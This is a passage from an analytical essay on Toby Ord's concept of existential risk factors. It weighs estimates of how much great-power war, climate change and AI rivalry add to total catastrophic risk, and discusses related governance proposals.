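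The wording of the question also matters. In the book, Ord asks what would follow if one *knew* there would be no war. In the interview, he imagines pressing a button that prevents it. Knowing that the century will be peaceful would suggest that it will also have careful leaders and working institutions, which lower other risks anyway. The button would prevent war but wouldn't provide those leaders or institutions. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate of a tenth for the book's question should therefore probably give a somewhat lower estimate for the button, which is closer to what a policy could achieve.

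The estimate of 1 in 60 is hard to reconcile with a low chance of war, unless much of the added risk comes from the fear of war. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord quoted the book's view that a great-power war seemed almost unthinkable within the decade and unlikely for the foreseeable future, though a century is a long time. If only actual war mattered, its contribution would be the chance of war multiplied by the risk that a war adds. If the chance of war over the century were 10%, a war would have to add almost 17 percentage points, doubling total risk, for the contribution to reach 1 in 60. If the chance were 35%, a war would have to add about 5 points.

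### How likely is a great-power war?

The 35% figure comes from *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (2022) by Stephen Clare, who posted it as poppinfresh. It is his approximate estimate of the chance of a serious direct conflict by 2100 between the great powers he considered, which were the United States, China, India and Russia. He put the chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War in the same period at about 10%. Clare did most of the work at Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, after reading several long literature reviews and speaking to about 20 experts.

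Clare later raised the first figure to about 45%, using a calculation that shows how little the long peace since 1945 tells us about whether war has become less likely. Great powers have historically fought about two wars a century. At a constant 2% a year, the chance of 77 years without one is 0.98 to the power of 77, or 21%, so the peace could be luck. But nuclear deterrence, trade and other changes may also have made war less likely. Clare modelled this as an 80% fall in the annual chance, which raises the chance of 77 peaceful years to 73%. He started with 65% confidence in the constant rate and lowered it to 35% after accounting for the years of peace. The chance of war in the next 77 years is 79% at the constant rate and 27% at the lower rate, and the average is 45% when each is weighted by his updated confidence in it.

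Clare also put the chance of a war that kills everyone at about 1%. Past war deaths roughly follow a power law, and he extended that curve far beyond any recorded war, to the death of the whole human population. He had doubts about this estimate, because it is hard to see how even an escalating world war would reach every farmer in Australia. Five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety shared his doubts and put the chance of extinction through war at 0.1%. They put the chance of a great-power war this century at 23.5%, about half of Clare's later figure.

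### Clare's pathways from war to catastrophe

No past war came close to ending civilisation, and populations recovered quickly even from the world wars. So Clare tried to set out the steps by which a future war could end civilisation, and gave each step a probability.

Clare thought most of the routes were very unlikely. Nuclear weapons would have to be used and then cause a severe nuclear winter, which he thought had perhaps a 5% chance of following a large exchange. The winter would then have to end civilisation for good. He put the chance of a global totalitarian takeover after a war at 1%, and the chance that such a takeover would be permanent at another 1%, so the chance of a victorious state imposing its values on the world forever was 1 in 10,000. He also gave a 1 in 10,000 chance that a second disaster would finish off a world weakened by the war.

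For the second disaster, Clare relied on Luisa Rodriguez's analysis of a catastrophe that leaves only 800,000 people alive. If they lived in 80 groups and each group had a 90% chance of dying out, the chance of losing every group would be about 1 in 4,600. This is less reassuring than it looks, because the calculation treats the groups' fates as independent, and a worldwide famine would threaten all of them at once. The calculation also leaves out a collapse that people survive but never recover from.

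More than 99% of the risk in Clare's model comes from weapons that nobody has invented yet. He gave these ranges:

| | Without a great-power war | With a great-power war |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative new weapons invented | over 50% | over 50% |
| Deployed, if invented | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| Existential catastrophe, if deployed | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

He estimated a 1–2% chance of existential disaster by 2100 from all the pathways combined, which he said was close to Ord's estimate.

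Ord and Clare reached similar numbers by adding up different things, so their agreement is weaker than it looks. Clare's model leaves out international tension short of war, which is central to Ord's reasoning because that reasoning rests on cooperation and on states building fewer weapons. Clare omitted tension because he could not tell how large its net effect was, or even whether it raises or lowers risk. Tension makes it harder for states to cooperate and speeds up the development of dangerous weapons. But it may also speed up defensive technology, and a divided world is less likely to make the same mistake everywhere.

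Clare's total also differs from a contribution in Ord's sense, because new weapons could cause a catastrophe without a war. The midpoints of his ranges, with a 50% chance that such weapons are invented, give a 0.7% chance of catastrophe without a war and 3.2% with one. If the chance of war is 35%, the average is 1.5%. If war were certain not to happen, the 0.7% would remain, so the risk would fall by only about 0.9 percentage points, a little over half of Ord's 1 in 60. This check is rough and its inputs are very rough, as Clare expected some of his probabilities to change tenfold with more research.

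Several of the academics he consulted "kind of hated" the model, as he put it, because it lacked feedback loops, such as new weapons making rivals more afraid of each other. It also left out rogue states and regional conflicts that draw in the great powers. In a comment, Stefan Schubert pointed out that if future weapons carry most of the risk, the states that matter are those likely to develop them. These could include Britain, France or Israel, while Russia's current nuclear arsenal might matter less than it seems.

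Clare still concluded that the subject deserved much more work. In 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a later guide for people choosing careers, he places such a war among the most pressing problems, partly because competition over advanced AI may increase the danger.

### Climate change and double catastrophes

Ord's table lists climate change as a direct risk of 1 in 1,000. He told Wiblin and colleagues that its contribution as a risk factor is probably somewhat larger, between about 0.1% and 1%, but stressed that these were very rough guesses. Without climate change, the people who now fight it could work on other dangers, and governments would have one less thing to quarrel over. Koehler suggested that this made climate change a distraction. Ord preferred to call it a stressor on national and international relations, because "distraction" makes it sound mild.

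A stressor of this kind matters most if it worsens the largest risks. Ord suggested that even moderate warming might raise the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth. With the figures in his table, climate change would then contribute about 1.1 percentage points, just above the top of his range.

Ord was more sceptical of "double catastrophes", in which climate change weakens humanity and something else destroys it. Two independent events that each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of both happening. Even if one makes the other more likely, the added risk may still be small. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme climate change, and that it would multiply the risk from natural pandemics by ten. Ord puts the natural pandemic risk at about 1 in 10,000, so the extra risk is only about 1 in 22,000.

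However, this arithmetic depends heavily on which kind of pandemic we consider. If extreme climate change only doubled the risk from engineered pandemics, which Ord puts at 1 in 30, the extra risk would be about 1 in 600, more than his estimate for nuclear war. So double catastrophes can matter when the second catastrophe is one of the large risks, though they are negligible when it is rare.

Ord acknowledged that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk rate climate change as a much bigger existential risk than he does, largely because of its effects as a risk factor and because they worry more about the collapse of civilisation. Luke Kemp, one of the centre's researchers, opens *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* with a 1988 conference declaration that ranked climate risks "second only to a global nuclear war". As Kemp and Cremer had argued about hazards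 in general, one failure can set off the next. In that case, the two chances of 1 in 100 are not independent, and multiplying them gives too low an answer.

Wiblin wondered whether people find these stories convincing because extra detail makes them vivid, even though every added step makes a story less likely. Ord thought he might be right but was wary of this kind of argument, since one can find a bias to explain away almost any opinion. He said he had found it hard to make the numbers add up to a large contribution, but that few other people had tried much, and he invited them to put together the most frightening combinations they could. Until someone does, his range for climate change is no better supported than his estimate of a tenth for war.

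### Factors that might work in reverse

Using the formula requires knowing which end of the scale is safer. To find risk factors, Ord suggests looking for things that put stress on humanity or on its ability to make good decisions. He lists global economic stagnation, environmental collapse and a breakdown of the international order, and adds that even the threat of these could cause enough discord to raise risk.

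Michael Aird objected to the first item on the list, stagnation. He thought it probably does raise existential risk, but found it plausible that it lowers the risk in some circumstances. Growth funds safety measures and may ease conflict, but it also brings dangerous technologies sooner. It might make the world safer while the world is poor but more dangerous once it is rich. Aird pointed to a paper that seemed to find that growth lowers total risk over the long run but might raise the annual risk for a while.

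Ord's framework allows for such cases. Elsewhere in the book he discusses variables that raise risk over part of their range and lower it over another, and he says they need a more complex treatment than a simple risk or security factor. Aird argued that Ord should have presented growth as a possible example. This matters in practice because a campaign to speed up growth could raise existential risk while its supporters believed they were strengthening a security factor. Great-power war is a clearer example of a risk factor, since hardly anyone thinks that fighting one would make humanity more secure.

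### The pull towards diffuse work

Ord called the idea of risk factors "a dangerous observation" because almost anything that people already value, such as better education, might lower existential risk a little. He feared that the field might lose its focus if people who care about existential risk used this as a reason to leave neglected problems, where each person can achieve more, for general work that many others already support. But he also thought that without the concept, the field was too insular and too fixed on separate hazards.

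A factor that contributes a lot to risk is not necessarily a good one to work on. Its contribution is how much risk would fall if the factor disappeared entirely, which no project can achieve. Some factors are large because almost everything in society affects them, so one more person working on them makes very little difference. But a project that removed just one hundredth of the contribution of great-power war would lower total risk by about 1 in 6,000, which is more than eliminating every natural risk in Ord's table. Whether any project could do that depends on tractability, which cannot be judged from the size of the factor.

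Ord would keep the work narrow. On climate change, for example, millions of people already campaign for lower emissions, so he would rather see more research on how likely extreme warming is, how bad it would be and whether humanity could survive it.

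## Uses of the risk-factor concept in AI governance

Ord's table gives unaligned AI a single entry, 1 in 10. But AI can also raise the other risks in the table, for instance by helping someone design a pathogen or by making two nuclear powers more afraid of each other. In these cases AI is a risk factor, and it need not be very advanced to be one.

### Pathways from present-day AI

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen used Ord's definition of a risk factor to trace how the AI of 2022, or AI clearly on its way by then, could raise the risks he discusses. Their pathways start with AI shifting power among states, companies and citizens, and with AI changing how people get information.

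The longest pathways involve rivalry between states. If two states each fear the other's lead in AI, both hurry, and developers skip safety work. If they are still skipping it when someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work, the risk from unaligned AI rises. The race also diverts money and attention from other dangers. If it leads to war, states have more reason to build or use nuclear and biological weapons. Cyberattacks matter in this scheme only because they worsen relations between states.

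Other pathways run through social media, where AI systems select what people see and favour content that makes them angry. This polarises the public, who then elect politicians who refuse to compromise, and laws against existential risks stall. Misinformation also weakens the response to a pandemic, because quarantine and vaccination depend on public trust. A few pathways have fewer steps. Training large models emits carbon, and AI surveillance could help a repressive regime last indefinitely, which would itself be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition.

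Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew these relationships as a diagram but did not measure them. They tentatively compared factors by counting arrows. State rivalry looked especially important because it acts on five of their six sources of risk, while surveillance looked less important because it acts on only one. They called such inferences "speculative at best", and Ord's table shows why, since a factor that acts on one large risk can matter more than one that acts on several small ones. The table puts dystopian scenarios in a row with a 1 in 50 risk. A factor that raised only that row by a tenth would add 0.2 percentage points to the sum of the risks, while one that raised nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage by a tenth each would add only 0.03.

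The diagram also leaves out AI's benefits, which the two researchers acknowledged but chose not to assess. This is a bigger gap than the missing numbers, because Ord defines a factor's contribution as the net difference it makes to risk. AI can help attackers break into networks, but it can also help defenders spot intruders. The diagram therefore makes it plausible that AI raises other risks, but can't show that it does so on balance.

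### Harms that accumulate

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the *decisive* case, a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, abruptly destroys humanity or its prospects. In the *accumulative* case, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes a permanent collapse.

In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has worn away trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. People who no longer trust what they hear can't agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars, an outcome that none of the earlier harms would have caused alone.

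An accumulation is a route to catastrophe, whereas a risk factor is a condition that makes catastrophe more likely. Loss of trust can be part of both. In Kasirzadeh's story it is a step towards the collapse, while for Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen it is a reason why a government might fail to contain a pandemic. The difference affects how the risk is counted. Ord's table already includes engineered pandemics, so loss of trust only raises that estimate. The table may have no entry for the collapse of 2040, just as it has none for the pandemic and famine in Futerman's scenario. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, similarly lists epistemic erosion and concentration of power as accumulative risks and puts race dynamics under a separate heading.

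Kasirzadeh presents Ord as a proponent of the decisive view because Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "the decisive moment of human history". But that phrase refers to the moment when humanity loses its potential, and the causes of that loss may have built up for decades, so his framework allows for accumulation.

Kasirzadeh herself raises a harder objection, that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is so interconnected that a failure in one place can spread everywhere, as Covid did. This explains why a collapse might be global but not why it would be permanent, and the world's economies recovered from Covid.

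Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI for decisive risks, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. These bodies would give warning when the combined damage neared a critical threshold. She leaves the values of these thresholds to later research, and until they are set, the bodies would not know when to give warning.

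### Rivalry as a factor in AI risk

Conditions in the world can also make AI more dangerous. In its guide to great-power conflict, 80,000 Hours calls international tension an existential risk factor. It points out that the Cold War did harm without direct fighting between the superpowers. The world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986, and the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing the treaty that banned them.

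AI could revive this pattern because a country that leads in it might gain faster economic growth, better weapons and more influence over allies. The ability to track or disable a rival's nuclear arsenal would be especially destabilising. Leaders who fear that a rival is close to such an advance may strike before it arrives, or race ahead and neglect safety. Tension between countries has already disrupted work on other dangers. In 2022 China withdrew from climate talks with the United States over a dispute about Taiwan.

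The guide estimates a chance of between 0.05% and 2% that war directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century. This estimate leaves out the main concern here, that hostile states will build AI carelessly even if they never fight, so it doesn't measure how much tension between states contributes to existential risk in Ord's sense. Companies can race too, and Ord worried in his 2024 talk that this would push AI laboratories into riskier releases and make it harder for them to stop if their systems became too dangerous.

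Several papers from 2025 and 2026 explain how an AI race could lead to war. They share Ord's idea but describe mechanisms rather than contributions to total risk. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a racing state could lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI it builds. Rivals can count each other's missiles but can't measure the capabilities of each other's AI, so both might enter a war expecting to win. Pressure to decide quickly could also lead a nuclear power to let AI make launch decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions.

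Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that AI could find an opponent's nuclear submarines and missiles, which would make a first strike less risky for the attacker, and that a race leaves less time to negotiate. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a rival might attack a state's superintelligence project because it believed the fighting would stay limited. A race could also set off several dangers in sequence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the example of a race that ends with an authoritarian regime using AI to hack an autonomous weapons system.

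These arguments rest on theories of war and Cold War precedents, since nobody has observed a race to superintelligence that ended in war. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent opponent. They reply, with good reason, that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to launch. But they also list ways AI could promote peace, such as monitoring arms agreements, so the net effect is unclear here too.

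### Smaller wars

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, built causal models of civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts besides great-power wars to assess whether they contribute at least a tenth as much catastrophic risk as great-power war. One model multiplies the rate of smaller wars by the chance that great powers join on opposite sides, the chance that this creates pressure to escalate, and the chance that efforts to calm the situation fail. The researchers judged each step from case studies and published research.

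They concluded that smaller wars probably make great-power war more likely and increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. Part of the evidence on terrorism is how quickly armed groups adopt new weapons. For example, drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. The link between smaller wars and loss of control over AI was much more speculative. An army under pressure might deploy an AI system before testing it properly, or a weakened government might hand its decisions to an AI system. Both routes require highly capable AI to be available where these wars happen.

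Kempkey and colleagues say that their judgements concern the direction of each effect, not its size, and they don't estimate the risk from great-power war. Their main question, whether one danger is within a factor of ten of another, is about size, so it remains unanswered. They do show that the assumption of a large gap has had little scrutiny. They also recommend giving priority to variables that appear in several pathways, such as the quality of public information and the time leaders have to decide. This recommendation again relies on counting arrows, which has the same weakness here as in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram.

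### Ord on agreements between rivals

Ord now works at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. A 2025 interview with him, *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, included a segment on why policy debates "should dream much bigger". In another interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026, he said the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because their leaders will see the danger as AI improves. He considers it unworkable to race to build superintelligence first and disarm the other side. If the United States came close to neutralising China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a strong incentive to attack before the United States succeeded.

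Such an agreement would need verification, and Ord believes people give up on it too quickly. During the Cold War, the superpowers sawed bombers in half and pulled the pieces apart so the other side's spy planes could see the damage. He suggests that the two countries could destroy matching numbers of AI chips in a similar way.

He prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause implies that development will resume automatically, whereas lifting a moratorium requires a positive case. He accepts that a moratorium could backfire if computing power accumulated during it, or if many developers waited just below the limit, ready to race once the moratorium ended.

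In the terms of his book, a working treaty would be a security factor. Ord bases his case for it on the incentives of states, not on an estimate of how much it would lower total risk. He also warns that if AI systems speed up AI research, five years of progress could happen in one, and society could miss the smaller accidents that usually prompt regulation. His original estimate of 1 in 6 assumes that near misses will spur action, so skipping them would push the total risk towards his more pessimistic 1 in 3.

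### Choosing policies without numbers

Knowing whether a policy raises or lowers risk is enough for some decisions. Keeping nuclear launch decisions in human hands probably makes accidental war less likely and has few drawbacks, so a government can adopt the rule without estimating its effect on total risk. Policies with opposing effects are harder to judge. American export controls may slow China's AI development, but 80,000 Hours cites them as a sign of growing tension. Whether they raise or lower total risk depends on the sizes of the two effects, which a causal diagram without numbers doesn't show.

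Even a crude estimate of difficulty can change which problem people are advised to work on. 80,000 Hours counts five routes by which great-power conflict could lead to existential catastrophe, so easing tension would lower five risks at once. But it guesses that reducing the chance of conflict is at least ten times as hard as reducing a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same amount. It therefore advises most people to work on a specific risk unless they would be two or three times as effective at preventing war. 80,000 Hours admits that its guess of ten is very rough, and the comparison works best if the five risks are about equally large.

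*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes getting better numbers by having one team write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate their probability and cost. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 a government programme asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. To estimate a risk factor's contribution, the underwriters would have to assess each story twice, with the factor at its present level and at its minimum. No insurer has ever had to price the end of civilisation, so they would also be working far outside their experience.

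### Counting AI twice

Adding a factor's contribution to the table of risks counts some catastrophes twice, and AI makes this mistake especially easy because it is both a risk and a factor. The following percentages are hypothetical, and for simplicity no two catastrophes happen in the same future:

| | At present | Without advanced AI | Without state rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control to AI | 8 | 0 | 6 |
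| Engineered pandemics | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Nuclear war | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **Total risk** | **12** | **2.5** | **9.1** |
| **Contribution of the factor** | | **9.5** | **2.9** |

AI contributes 9.5 percentage points of risk, 8 directly and 1.5 by making pandemics and nuclear war more likely. The total is still 12%, not 13.5%, because the rows for pandemics and nuclear war already include that 1.5. The contributions of AI and rivalry also overlap, which is why their sum, 12.4 points, exceeds the total risk.

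Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics in the next century at 1 in 30. Evidence that language models help people make pathogens is a reason to raise that estimate only if he had not already allowed for such help.

Estimating the sizes of effects can also lead to a different choice than counting arrows on a diagram. With the hypothetical numbers, a safeguard that completely stopped AI from helping to make pathogens would lower total risk by 1 point. Diplomacy that removed a quarter of the rivalry would lower it by about 0.7 points, if the effect is proportional. Counting arrows would favor the diplomacy, because rivalry affects all three risks and the safeguard affects only one.
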